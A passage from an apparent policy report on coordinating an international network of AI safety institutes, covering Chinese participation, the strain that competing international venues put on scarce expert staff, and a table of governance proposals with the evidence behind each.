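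The Network could keep sensitive testing among its members while discussing incident definitions with China. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting China as an associate member, or particular Chinese researchers and institutions as observers. Existing members would have to consent, and the United States might refuse. If it did, the UN would be an obvious place to discuss definitions, since both countries belong to it.

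### Pressure or distraction

New venues compete for the same people. CSIS warned in 2024 that international initiatives all draw on a small community of officials who understand AI safety. If five venues each need one full-time expert from every institute, they take up a quarter of the technical staff at an institute with 20 but only 5% at one with 100. The smallest institutes would have to choose between attending meetings and running tests. Each new venue also gives governments a reason to delay a task, because they can leave it to another body.

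Working through other international forums is worth the trouble when they supply something that the Network lacks. The Paris call brought in developers, the G20 can bring in heads of government, and the UN and the Shanghai organisation can bring in China. These forums are more likely to scatter effort if each starts its own evaluation framework. The institutes could reduce this problem by offering all of them the same guide, incident definitions and test reports.

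| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who must consent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat and tiered membership | Nobody organises the common work | All ten members, and whoever pays | Theory of how networks work, but no trial among AI institutes |
| A few projects with dates | Vague promises | The participating members | Joint exercises produced results in time for meetings |
| Named institute with a backup | Each institute waits for another | The named institutes and the coordinator | Lead institutes completed joint tests, but Irish data protection cases show the risk of a bottleneck |
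| Sharing results by category | Results stay with one institute | The tester, its government and usually the developer | Published British tests informed others, but private sharing is hard to observe |
| Running a partner's tests | Testers neglect other members' needs | The tester, the partner and the developer | The Swahili tests show the need, and secure test environments exist only as early prototypes |
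| Registry of response plans | Slow or conflicting responses | Each participant, plus governments if there are penalties | Practice in public health is encouraging, but players broke costly pledges in experiments |
| A date after which willing members start | Waiting for unanimity | Only those taking part | Nine members held two exercises without the United States |
| Screened access to results | Little reward for building capacity | Institutes that have results to share | Strong growth under IOSCO's original memorandum, slow growth under its second |
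| Peer review of test methods | Undetected errors | The institute under review | Basel reviews and the Network's pilot both led to corrections |
| Public list of tasks | Forgotten or late work | The coordinator and the institutes named | Basel's monitoring helped willing members but did not stop costly delays |
| Influence in proportion to contributions | Free riding | All ten members | None from AI institutes so far |
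| Paris call and G20 | Lack of political support | Governments, and companies in the Paris call | Too recent to judge, although G20 leaders did step in during the 2008 crisis |
| Verification and protocols with China | Incompatible methods and no Chinese participation | The Chinese government and the members taking part | Cold War precedents and expert judgment |
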